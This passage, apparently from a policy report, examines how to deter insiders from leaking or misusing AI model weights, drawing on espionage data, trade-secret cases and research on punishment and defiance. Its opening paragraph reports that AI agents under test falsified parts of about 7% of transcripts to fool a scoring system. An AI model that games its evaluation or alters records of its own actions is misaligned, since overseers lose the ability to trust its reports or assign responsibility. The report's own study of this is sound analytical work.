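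The models can also damage the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts reviewed, making it look as though they had run a different command. The changes were small, and the agents were trying to fool the test's scoring system rather than investigators. But investigators of a future leak may have to work out whether an engineer told an agent to copy files or the agent did so on its own. An engineer who gave the order would have an obvious reason to blame the agent, and a record that the agent could alter would not prove which of them was responsible.

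The investigations so far have focused on OpenAI as a company. In August, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it and officials in other states asked it to preserve documents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### How developers watch their own staff

Outsiders know little about how AI developers monitor insiders. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes plausible controls at a leading company, including limits on how much data can leave the network, approval by more than one person for access to the most sensitive files, and software that looks for unusual behaviour. This description is an assumption based on public documents, and no one has checked it at every company.

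An engineer can memorise an idea or photograph a page of code, but leaking a large model's weights means moving an enormous file. A limit on outgoing data would either stop the transfer or force the engineer to spread it over a long period, which gives monitors more time to notice.

In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the best-known recommendations on the subject. They advised developers to keep all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, give fewer people access, set up insider-threat programmes and hire outsiders to test their defences.

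Reducing access may help more than any of the penalties under debate. If 100 people had access in the earlier example instead of 1,000, and they were no more likely to leak than the others, the chance of at least one leak in a year would fall from about 63% to about 10%. Investigators would also have 100 suspects instead of 1,000, which should make a leak easier to trace and the threat of punishment more credible to those who still have access.

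Former employees describe OpenAI's practices less favorably. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had complained about security to the company's leaders and board since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). Some thought management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. One complaint was that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many projects unrelated to their own work.

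OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security, and that the shared code does not include model weights or much of its most sensitive work. The anonymous accounts are therefore better evidence about how OpenAI protects research secrets than about how it protects the weights. OpenAI has also recently changed its approach, reportedly moving a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August 2026. In October, federal agents arrested one of its engineers on a charge of planting a recording device at its offices.

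In 2025 OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, which tries to stop staff from passing model weights and other secrets to outsiders. Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company confirmed the dismissals and said it needed to adapt the team to a wider range of threats as it grew. Outsiders can't tell whether the reorganisation improved or weakened the team, because OpenAI does not publish how many people monitor insiders or how many violations they find.

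Delaney and colleagues propose that developers tell regulators in confidence how many employees and contractors can reach the weights, whether the company logs all use of its internal models, how many people it has flagged as a concern and what happened after each security violation. The proposal would keep the details from the public because a malicious insider could use them to find gaps. A company could still tell its staff that a regulator receives this information, which might raise the perceived risk of being caught.

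### Outside auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily promised the White House that they will set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors may start work before they have standards to apply.

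How much auditors find will depend on who chooses and pays them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. AI auditors would have to judge security practices, which are harder to measure than emissions, so a lenient auditor might be harder to catch.

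METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident was more independent than an ordinary audit in one respect, because METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it did accept about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models for its analysis. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They also admit that, while writing, they were somewhat concerned about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in.

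The investigation mainly concerned the models' behaviour and did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, so it was not meant to establish which managers or engineers should have stopped the tests. An auditor whose findings are meant to support penalties would have to examine staff decisions, and employees might say less if they could be punished for what they said.

An auditor could also directly measure the chance that a violation is noticed. Delaney and colleagues suggest security tests that simulate a malicious insider. For example, a developer could let an auditor stage 20 attempts to copy a harmless file that its systems treat as model weights. If the security team noticed 10 of them, the best estimate would be 50%, although with so few attempts the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. Even a rough estimate would be more informative than a list of the developer's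 security tools.

### What closer monitoring costs

A monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people, because leakers are so rare. In the example of 1,000 staff, there would be about one leaker a year. A system that caught 90% of leakers and wrongly flagged only 1% of everyone else each year would flag about eleven innocent employees for every leaker it caught. Managers who treated a flag as proof would do great harm to innocent people. If they learned to ignore flags because most were false, they would miss the leaker as well.

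Closer monitoring can also make staff less cooperative. In a laboratory experiment published in 2006, the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld assigned participants to play employers and employees. Each employer could either require the employee to contribute a minimum amount or trust the employee to decide. Most employees gave less when the employer imposed the minimum, apparently because they took it as a sign of distrust. The participants were students playing for small sums, so the result may not apply to engineers guarding dangerous files, but it is consistent with the field experiment on telephone fundraisers, in which employees' responses to monitoring depended on how well they thought the company treated them.

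Security measures also slow research. OpenAI reports that its new security and monitoring measures have required substantial engineering work and caused significant delays. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI as a researcher in April 2026, argued that AI leaders in such close competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security", according to AsiaOne. Some of this work and delay comes from isolating the models and would arise even if every employee were honest. But requiring a colleague's approval every time a researcher opens a file, or separating teams that used to share their results, would slow honest staff every day to prevent rare thefts.

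The burden on employees depends on what the company monitors. Reading their private messages or scoring their loyalty would intrude on everyone, and employment and privacy law may limit both practices. A log of who copied the weights affects far fewer people, and engineers are more likely to accept it because its purpose is obvious. It would also provide much of the evidence needed to trace a leak. A developer that wants a stronger deterrent could start with this log and add broader surveillance only if the log missed too many staged thefts.

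## Why insiders break the rules and which of them sanctions can reach

Monitoring and prison sentences deter people who weigh the consequences before they act. Insiders differ in how much they do this and in what they hope to gain. An access log would worry an engineer who secretly copies files to get a better-paid job, but not one who launches an unapproved model to become famous and wants people to notice.

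The table sorts insiders by their main motive. The last column is a judgement, because no study has compared how insiders with different motives respond to threats. The table leaves out people who act on conviction, some of whom accept punishment in order to be heard.

| Main motive | What the person weighs | What could change the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Money or a new job | Extra income against exposure, a lost career and prison | Mainly certainty |
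| Loyalty to another state | The state's gain and protection against the risk of arrest | Certainty, but only while the person is within reach |
| Grievance | The satisfaction of hurting the employer against a job that already seems worthless | Certainty to some extent, severity hardly at all |
| Status | Admiration now against a punishment that seems remote | Certainty, if a real consequence follows quickly |
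| Ambition | Credit for being first against the reaction of peers and the authorities | Severity, where the present penalty is small or unclear |
| Pressure from others | Prison against losing a friend or exposing relatives to harm | Neither on its own |
| Carelessness | Nothing, at the moment of the mistake | Neither |

### Americans who spied

The longest record of insiders' motives comes from espionage. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, covers 209 American citizens who passed on secrets or tried to. Working mainly from press reports and books, researchers collected the cases and judged each person's main motive. The first three columns of figures show how many people had each main motive, grouped by when they began spying. The last column counts everyone in the latest group who had the motive at all, so one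 person can appear in several rows.

| Motive | Main motive, 1947–79 | Main motive, 1980–89 | Main motive, 1990–2015 | Any part, 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 | 37 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 | 30 |
| Grievance | 12 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Pleasing someone | 5 | 7 | 7 | 22 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Recognition | 0 | 1 | 1 | 18 |
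| People in the group | 68 | 74 | 67 | 67 |

Money was the main motive for nearly two-thirds of those who began in the 1980s, but in the latest group loyalty to another country or cause was almost as common. Herbig lists a broader definition of which cases count among the likely reasons for the rise in loyalty as a motive. The latest group includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export controls or worked as unregistered foreign agents.

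Recognition was the main motive for only one of the 67 people in the latest group, but it played a part for 18. Two-thirds of the 67 had more than one motive, so a penalty that outweighs the money may still fail to deter someone who also resents a manager.

Spying seldom paid. Of the 50 people in the latest group whose earnings are known, 34 received nothing. Over the whole period, the authorities intercepted about half of the unpaid spies before they had passed anything on. People who spy for money thus often misjudge the gain as well as the risk, and an employer could tell its staff how little most earlier spies earned.

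Herbig's data cannot show which motives sanctions deter best, because they exclude people whom the threat of punishment stopped. Suppose, hypothetically, that money tempts 100 people and loyalty to another state tempts another 100, and that the threat of prison deters 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The offenders would then be 20 people motivated by money and 80 motivated by loyalty. A researcher who studied only offenders would wrongly conclude that loyalty was the more common temptation.

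Spies who were never caught are also missing from the data, and they may be more likely to have had professional help from a foreign intelligence service. The motives are partly guesswork. Herbig notes that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest, and that for some of them these explanations are the only evidence of motive.

### Thefts around a resignation

Theft from companies is closer to the AI case. By 2011, CERT, a security research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had collected more than 550 cases of insiders who stole information, sabotaged computer systems or committed fraud. Moore, Cappelli and colleagues examined 35 of the thefts in *Insider Theft of Intellectual Property for Business Advantage*. They concentrated on people who wanted to use the information in a new job or their own business, and left out those who stole it to sell, so their sample provides little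 evidence about an engineer who sells model weights.

CERT found that many of the thieves took files within 30 days of leaving. Cyderes, a security company that summarises CERT's findings, reports that about 40% of thieves were moving to a competitor and a third wanted to start a business. CERT therefore advised companies to look closely at what departing employees had copied. *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (Moore, McIntire and colleagues, 2013) sets out the case for this approach.

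Becker's theory helps explain the timing. An employer cannot dismiss someone who has already resigned, and the files become more useful once that person has a new employer or an investor to impress. In an earlier example, a researcher's expected penalty equaled about 1.34 years in prison, mostly because exposure would end the researcher's career. If the researcher has a job waiting with an employer who would not mind the exposure, only the prison term is left, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.26 years.

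But the clustering may look stronger than it is. Companies often check the accounts of people who leave, especially for a competitor, so they are more likely to discover thefts from an employee's final weeks. CERT also relied heavily on court records and press reports, which omit thefts that companies settled privately or never noticed. And most people who leave steal nothing, even if most thieves act shortly before they leave.

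Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, fits the pattern only partly. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of Google's AI secrets to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, while he was negotiating a job with one Chinese company and founding another. He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, but a check limited to his last 30 days could have missed the uploads.

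Google had records of the uploads but did not notice them at the time. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into a note-taking program and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. Google searched his past network activity in late December 2023, after learning that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company. The Wire China reports that Google went to the FBI within days, and that agents searched his home and took his passport on January 6, 2024. He had a one-way ticket to Beijing for the next day, according to the indictment.

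In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the jury's seven convictions for economic espionage but upheld seven for trade secret theft. He found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The evidence showed links to Chinese companies, but The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* distinguishes such companies from the Chinese state.

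On September 1 the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts, followed by two years of supervision, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Miller reports a fine of $2,500, but Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) reports $25,000. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

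Each theft count carried a maximum of 10 years, so the sentence was less than a tenth of the maximum for a single count. Other engineers have received longer sentences. Chenguang Gong, who pleaded guilty to stealing missile-detection technology from a California company, got 46 months and a $100,000 fine, according to the US Department of Justice. Anthony Levandowski, who took self-driving car files from Google before leaving to start his own company, got 18 months in 2020, but President Trump pardoned him before he served any time. An engineer who looked up these cases would expect between zero and four years in prison, and doubling the statutory maximum might hardly change that expectation.

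The recommended sentence in trade secret cases depends largely on the size of the loss. Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss (MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026)). A court might value a leading model's weights at hundreds of millions of dollars, which would make the recommended sentence much longer. But for an engineer who wants a better job, losing their career would probably still matter more than the sentence, unless the new employer asked for the files.

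### Foreign backing and the chance to leave

Domestic penalties depend on the offender still being in the country. Suppose an engineer who stays would face a 50% chance of conviction and a 10-year sentence, but has a 70% chance of leaving permanently before any arrest. The overall chance of conviction is then 15%. A legislature would have to raise the sentence to about 33 years to restore the original expected sanction, or longer for anyone who discounts the future.

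Flight is a central issue in the case of an OpenAI engineer whom federal agents arrested in October 2026. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an encrypted recorder on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. Prosecutors charged the engineer, a Saudi citizen, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, a charge that carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI says nobody took any weights, source code or customer data, according to Constantin's *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US* (2026). No court is reported to have ruled on the charge.

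According to ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026), prosecutors told the court that the former OpenAI engineer had been days away from flying to Saudi Arabia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. They also said that a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture, and that a Saudi military official had paid for his wife and son to leave the day after the arrest. The defence replied that he had bought one-way tickets for paternity leave more than two weeks before the alleged offence, and that he was about to become an American citizen. The court ordered him to stay in custody (Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*). Ding, by contrast, had remained free between the verdict and the sentence because Judge Chhabria did not consider him a flight risk (Bloomberg Government's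 *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*).

If the allegations about the Saudi contacts are true, they illustrate how a foreign sponsor can weaken other deterrents besides the threat of prison. A sponsor can offer a new job, a home and help for the family, which makes losing an American career less of a threat. It can also negotiate an agent's release. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, received a 20-year sentence in 2022 for trying to steal aircraft engine secrets, but the United States sent him home in a prisoner exchange two years later. Eight of the spies in Herbig's data escaped prosecution by defecting, although all eight had begun spying before 1990.

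Not every foreign engineer has a sponsor, and many have as much to lose in the United States as their American colleagues do. So nationality alone is a poor predictor of whom a sanction would deter. Herbig's data do not help here, because they cover only American citizens and would exclude both Ding and the OpenAI engineer.

Deferred pay may restrain people whom a court could not reach. Prosecutors say the OpenAI engineer told his royal contact he would not leave the company until he had stayed long enough to keep his stock. In 1974, Gary Becker and George Stigler proposed a similar arrangement for police and other officials, under which anyone dismissed for misconduct would lose a large sum. An AI developer could write contracts that let it take back stock from a former employee who leaked weights, which would restore some of the threat that ends when an employee resigns. A rich government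 could still compensate the employee, and the developer may be unable to recover anything once the employee has sold the stock and moved the money abroad.

Governments can also penalize those who benefit from a theft. In October 2026 the US government sanctioned Ding's company and four entities in MiraclePlus, a group of Chinese investors (China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026)). Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. These sanctions could make investors warier of a founder who offers a former employer's technology, but they would have little effect on a state intelligence service that doesn't need American money.

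### Grievance and status

Joshua Schulte wrote hacking tools for the CIA. He fell out with a colleague and then with his managers, who revoked some of his access rights, and he secretly restored his access. In April 2016 he copied a huge collection of the agency's tools and passed it to WikiLeaks, which began publishing it the following March. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and for possessing child sexual abuse images. The judge said he had been driven by anger and spite rather than altruism.

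Someone like Schulte leaks to hurt his employer, so a more damaging leak attracts him more. Keeping a job he hates is worth little to him. Schulte also knew that the law punished leaks of secret material severely, and longer sentences would probably not have stopped him, though one case doesn't show how many other angry employees the existing penalties stopped.

A higher chance of detection might have deterred Schulte. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. The reviewers thought the CIA might never have discovered the theft if WikiLeaks had not published the files. Schulte had helped run the system and knew its weaknesses. After his arrest, he used a smuggled phone in jail to try to get more secrets out, which fits Stigler's warning about people who have little left to lose.

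Employers can reduce some grievances by dealing with complaints fairly, and they can end a person's access to sensitive files when a conflict becomes serious. The CIA tried to cut off Schulte's access but left him able to restore it. Before dismissing an engineer, an AI developer could have someone outside the engineer's team close all of the engineer's accounts.

Jack Teixeira, a computer technician in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, shared classified documents, many about the war in Ukraine, with a group of friends on the chat service Discord. He wanted admiration and received no money. Agents arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21, and a court sentenced him to 15 years in prison in 2024.

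His superiors had already caught him taking notes on classified intelligence in September 2022 and told him to stop. In October they told him to stop searching for intelligence unrelated to his work. He kept his access and went on posting. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people, some of whom had known about his behaviour and failed to report it properly. The warnings may even have lowered his perceived risk, since he had been caught more than once with little consequence.

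The threat of a long prison sentence is a weak deterrent for someone who can impress his friends tonight. But people who leak for status are easier to catch than spies, because they need an audience and its members can tell others. A quick, modest penalty could have worked better on Teixeira than the distant prospect of prison. Suspending his access after the first warning would have stopped most of the leaks, whether or not it deterred him. Similar audiences exist for AI, such as the private Discord group that gained access to Claude Mythos Preview.

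### Ambition

He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, announced in November 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. His team had used a forged ethics approval. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. The court found that he had acted for fame and profit.

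This is the closest parallel to an unauthorized deployment, because an expert used a powerful technique without the required approval. He hid the work while it was under way, but he had always meant to reveal it, and had hired a publicist and recorded videos for the announcement. Better detection would have mattered only if it had exposed the project before the pregnancies, when somebody could still have stopped it.

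He seems to have misjudged how people would react. He expected them to eventually accept his work, as they had accepted the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation, but other scientists condemned him and his university dismissed him. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade the procedure but set no criminal penalty, so prosecutors used the law against unlicensed medicine. China added a specific offence in 2021, with a maximum sentence of seven years. If Nagin is right that the first months of a possible sentence deter most, an explicit threat of even one year might have changed He's mind in 2018, and raising the maximum from seven years to 14 now would matter much less.

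The same reasoning applies to an executive who wants to be first to launch a new kind of model. The executive's name will be on the announcement, so the chance of detection is already close to 100%, and deterrence depends on whether a serious penalty follows. Customers, investors and scientific peers can also reduce the gain by refusing to reward the launch, though they may not if the model is very good.

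The threat of punishment may work better on the people an ambitious leader needs than on the leader. The Shenzhen court also convicted two of He's colleagues, who received shorter sentences, one of them suspended. They took a similar legal risk for much less of the fame. Launching a model also takes engineers who would get little credit for it. A law that made them personally liable for knowingly bypassing a required approval would give them a reason to refuse. It would need to exempt junior staff who reasonably believed someone had approved the launch.

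### Pressure from other people

Blackmail is rare in the espionage data. Coercion was nobody's main motive after 1979. Among the 67 people in the latest group, it played a part for only two, while the wish to please someone played a part for 22. About 40% of that group were recruits rather than volunteers, and family or friends brought in two in five of the recruits. Herbig describes Tai Shen Kuo, a New Orleans furniture importer who made friends easily. His Chinese contact encouraged him to find out from friends in government jobs what Washington was planning.

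An insider who is drawn in through a series of small requests may not feel like an offender. The first request can be harmless, such as for an opinion on a published paper, and each later one is only slightly worse. The insider never compares the whole benefit with the whole penalty. A clear rule about which contacts to report would help more than a longer prison sentence, because it gives the insider a polite reason to say no while refusing is still easy.

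A severe penalty can backfire in cases of real coercion. If a foreign intelligence service threatens an engineer's parents, fear for them may outweigh the prospect of 20 years in prison. Once the engineer has handed over one file, the service can also threaten to reveal that crime, and a heavier sentence makes this threat more powerful. The engineer needs somebody at the company or in government who can protect the family and will treat an early confession leniently.

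### Carelessness

Herbig counted only deliberate offences, so the espionage data do not cover carelessness. The threat of punishment could make engineers more careful in general, but people who are already trying to get something right have limited room to try harder.

Malpractice law provides a partial test of whether the threat of sanctions prevents mistakes. In 2020 Michelle Mello and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of whether American doctors and hospitals provide better care when they face a greater risk of malpractice suits. Most of the studies found no connection. Insurance usually pays the damages, so this does not prove that prison terms would be equally ineffective. But doctors dread being sued even when they are insured, and this does not seem to have prevented many mistakes.

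Training helps if it changes what people do at the moment of risk. In 2006, the physician Peter Pronovost and colleagues described a project in which staff at 103 intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, began to follow a short checklist when they put tubes into patients' large veins. Nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step. The rate of bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds over 18 months. The project had no control group, and infections were probably falling elsewhere too, so the checklist may explain only part of the drop.

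General reminders to be careful seem to do much less. Grant Ho and colleagues sent simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Trained employees had a failure rate only 1.7% lower than untrained employees. An AI developer should not expect much from an annual security course.

Some behaviour that looks careless is a choice that sanctions can influence, as when a team knows it should check the network before every test but skips the check to meet a deadline. The research on certainty applies to such shortcuts, and a company could record whether each team did the check and respond every time one did not. An honest misunderstanding, like the one between Anthropic and its testing contractor, needs a different remedy. A program that tried to contact an outside address before every test, and cancelled the test if it succeeded, would have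 caught that mistake without relying on the threat of sanctions.

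## Martyrdom and backlash among people who act on conviction

Some people break a rule because they believe it is wrong, or that obeying it would make them complicit in something worse. Prison hurts them as much as anyone, but it can also serve their purpose. They may accept a sentence as part of doing their duty. A trial may draw more attention to the cause than the offence did. If the sentence looks cruel, bystanders may conclude that the authorities do not deserve obedience.

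Becker's formula can accommodate this with one extra term, m, which is the value to the offender of whatever the punishment does for the cause, in the same units as the punishment, f. A convicted offender then ends up with Y − f + m. If m is smaller than f, punishment still deters, but less than it would without m. If m is larger than f, a higher chance of conviction makes the offence more attractive. A longer sentence may not help, because a prisoner serving 20 years makes a better martyr than one serving two, so m rises along with f.

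In 1971, the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. In 2021, when he was 90, he disclosed part of another classified study and invited prosecutors to charge him. Reader Supported News' *Why Daniel Ellsberg Tried to Get Prosecuted Near His Life's End* explains that he wanted to test whether the Espionage Act could constitutionally apply to people who inform the public rather than a foreign power. The government didn't charge him, so he never got his test case.

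### Sherman's theory of defiance

The criminologist Lawrence Sherman (1993), in *Defiance, Deterrence, and Irrelevance*, tried to explain why punishment leads some people to stop offending and others to offend more. He called the second reaction defiance and argued that it occurs only when offenders consider the punishment unfair, see it as condemning them rather than what they did, have weak ties to the community that imposes it, and refuse to acknowledge the shame it causes. The table shows what the theory predicts when someone considers a punishment unfair.

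| | Accepts the shame | Denies the shame |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties to the community | Deterrence | No effect |
| Weak ties to the community | No effect, or some deterrence | Defiance |

Bouffard and Piquero (2010), in *Defiance Theory and Life Course Explanations of Persistent Offending*, tested defiance theory on 212 men born in Philadelphia in 1945 who had all had contact with the police. They compared the men's memories of their first encounter with whether the men had later encounters, and found what they call promising support for the theory. But the men gave their accounts years afterwards, and those with long records may have had other reasons to remember the police as unfair. Bouffard and Piquero also counted a man as denying shame if he said he had feared nothing after the encounter, which is at best an indirect measure.

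Sherman's theory covers defiance by groups as well as individuals. When someone leaks model weights, the defiance of colleagues who see the punishment matters more than the leaker's own. Most AI engineers have good jobs and plenty to lose, which suggests strong ties and little defiance. But an engineer can be devoted to colleagues and feel no loyalty to the legislators who wrote the law.

Bouffard and Piquero also describe a study of corporate crime in which people counted the chance to challenge an unfair law as a benefit of breaking it. An unpopular AI law could therefore add to the temptation to break it.

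### Harsh measures in Northern Ireland and Israel

Most of the evidence that punishing some people provokes others comes from studies of political violence. Leaking a file is very different from planting a bomb, but researchers have few other large records of how people with a cause respond to punishment.

In *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland*, LaFree, Dugan and Korte (2009) used a statistical model to estimate how the risk of a new attack changed after each of six British measures against Irish republican violence between 1969 and 1992. According to a summary by the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, the risk rose after three measures, fell after one and did not clearly change after two.

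| Measure | Risk of new attacks afterwards |
|---|---|
| Curfew and house searches in the Falls area of Belfast, 1970 | No clear change |
| Internment of nearly 2,000 suspects, from 1971 | Higher |
| Operation Motorman, a surge of over 30,000 troops, 1972 | Lower |
| Treating jailed paramilitaries as ordinary criminals and giving local police charge of security, from the mid-1970s | Higher |
| Ambush of an IRA unit at Loughall, 1987 | No clear change |
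| Shooting of three IRA members in Gibraltar, 1988 | Higher |

Punishment can help a cause, as it did when Irish republican prisoners lost their political status. Ten of them starved themselves to death in protest in 1981, and voters elected one, Bobby Sands, to Parliament less than a month before he died.

The study had no comparison region that faced the same conflict without the British measures, so other events may explain some of the changes. Internment, for example, began when violence was already growing. The one success, Operation Motorman, is not clear evidence that the threat of punishment worked, because troops occupied districts that the IRA had controlled, which made attacks harder to carry out.

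Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, had much more data. They used Reuters reports to collect about 6,000 actions by the Israeli government between 1987 and 2004, most of them towards Palestinians, and rated each on a scale from full concessions to deadly force. They then compared the number of repressive and conciliatory actions each month with the number of Palestinian attacks the following month, controlling for attacks in earlier months.

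Dugan and Chenoweth found that more repression was not followed by fewer attacks in any of the three periods they studied. During the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, each extra repressive action was associated with about 2% more attacks the following month, and each extra conciliatory action with about 5% fewer. They suggest that the penalty for an attack falls on one person, while much of the gain goes to the movement.

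Their case for conciliation is weaker in the two earlier periods, when a few concessions were followed by more attacks and attacks fell only after larger numbers of concessions. Their coefficients put the turning points at about 7 concessions a month in the first period and 12 in the second, and Israel's monthly average was below the turning point in both. Their results for repression could also partly reflect good intelligence, if Israel acted more harshly when it expected attacks.

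Dugan and Chenoweth argue that repression backfires mainly when it hits uninvolved people. But in their estimates for the Second Intifada, attacks increased almost as much per Israeli action when Israel targeted suspects as when it hit uninvolved people, though the estimate for suspects was less certain. Efraim Benmelech and colleagues, whom they cite, found a clearer difference. Suicide attacks fell after Israel demolished the homes of attackers' families, but rose sharply after preventive demolitions unrelated to any particular attack. The political scientist Jason Lyall found an exception in Chechnya, where indiscriminate Russian violence reduced insurgent attacks by about 24% over three months.

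For people with a cause, the evidence indicates that harsh punishment often fails and sometimes backfires, especially when it seems to fall on the innocent. An AI developer that searched every employee's phone after one leak would risk such a backlash. The criminologist John Braithwaite (2018) makes the broader claim that defiance usually outweighs deterrence. That goes too far for crime in general, since extra police patrols and the threat of audits both reduced offending.

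### Money and sacred values

Rewards can backfire too. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, asked 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. In one experiment, settlers considered a deal in which Israel would give up 99% of the West Bank. A randomly chosen third saw only that deal. Another third saw the same deal with an added American payment to Israel of $1 billion a year for 100 years. The rest saw a version in which the Palestinians, in exchange, would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

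Money made the deals more acceptable to people who strongly opposed a compromise but did not rule it out in principle. It had the opposite effect on those who said no benefit could ever justify the compromise, a group that included 46% of the settlers. They became angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side worked better, reducing the odds of intense support for violence among the uncompromising settlers by about three-quarters.

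The experiments measured reactions to imaginary deals and offered rewards rather than punishments, so they do not show that a fine or prison term would provoke the same outrage. But they suggest that a bonus for staying quiet could insult an engineer who sees speaking out as a duty. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose stock worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the stock away. Contracts that let a developer take back stock may restrain an engineer who wants a better job, but they would be less likely to restrain someone like Kokotajlo.

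Developers could also use the finding on symbolic sacrifice. Engineers may accept a rule against publishing weights more readily if executives give up something important under the same rule, such as a profitable launch.

### Four people who leaked American secrets

Daniel Ellsberg told NPR in 2011 that he had "expected to go to prison for life" for leaking the Pentagon Papers (WYSO, *Daniel Ellsberg Expected Life in Prison After Leaking Pentagon Papers*, 2011). He had first taken the papers to antiwar senators, who turned him down. Prosecutors charged him with 12 felonies carrying up to 115 years in prison. According to UMass Amherst's *Wouldn’t you go to prison to help end this war?*, a judge dismissed the case in May 1973 because government agents had burgled his psychiatrist's office and committed other crimes against him.

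Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents in 2010. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), revealed mass surveillance programmes in 2013. Unlike most leakers, he asked journalists to name him, and told them he did not expect to see home again, according to The Guardian's *Edward Snowden* (2013). Reality Winner, another NSA contractor, mailed a single report on Russian interference in American elections to a news site in 2017.

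| Leaker | Penalty expected | Penalty received |
|---|---|---|
| Ellsberg | Life in prison | None |
| Manning | Life in prison or even death | 35 years, of which she served about seven before President Obama shortened the sentence |
| Snowden | Permanent exile, perhaps death | Criminal charges and exile in Russia, but no trial |
| Winner | Unclear; she sent the report anonymously and at first denied it | 63 months, of which she served about four years |

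Ellsberg, Manning and Snowden went ahead even though they expected penalties at or near the worst possible, so a higher statutory maximum could hardly have made them expect worse. Winner seems to have hoped that nobody would identify her, so she might have stopped if she had thought she was more likely to be caught. The FBI found her within days, partly because only six people had printed the report she leaked.

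Unlike many people in the experiment on unpaid court fines, Manning later did not give in to a punishment that was both swift and certain. In 2019 she refused to testify to a grand jury about WikiLeaks, and a judge jailed her and imposed fines that reached $1,000 a day. She spent about a year in jail. When the judge released her, strangers donated enough within days to cover the $256,000 she owed, which shows that supporters can take on at least the financial part of a punishment.

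Some of these leakers drew courage from people who had gone to prison before them. In a joint interview, *Is Whistleblowing Worth Prison or a Life in Exile?* (Snowden, Ellsberg and MacAskill, 2018), Ellsberg said that "courage is contagious" and that he would not have acted without the example of young men who went to prison rather than fight in Vietnam. Snowden watched a documentary about Ellsberg while deciding what to do. Common Dreams' *NSA Whistleblower Revealed* (2013) reports that Snowden also admired Manning, but told journalists that he had checked every document he disclosed.

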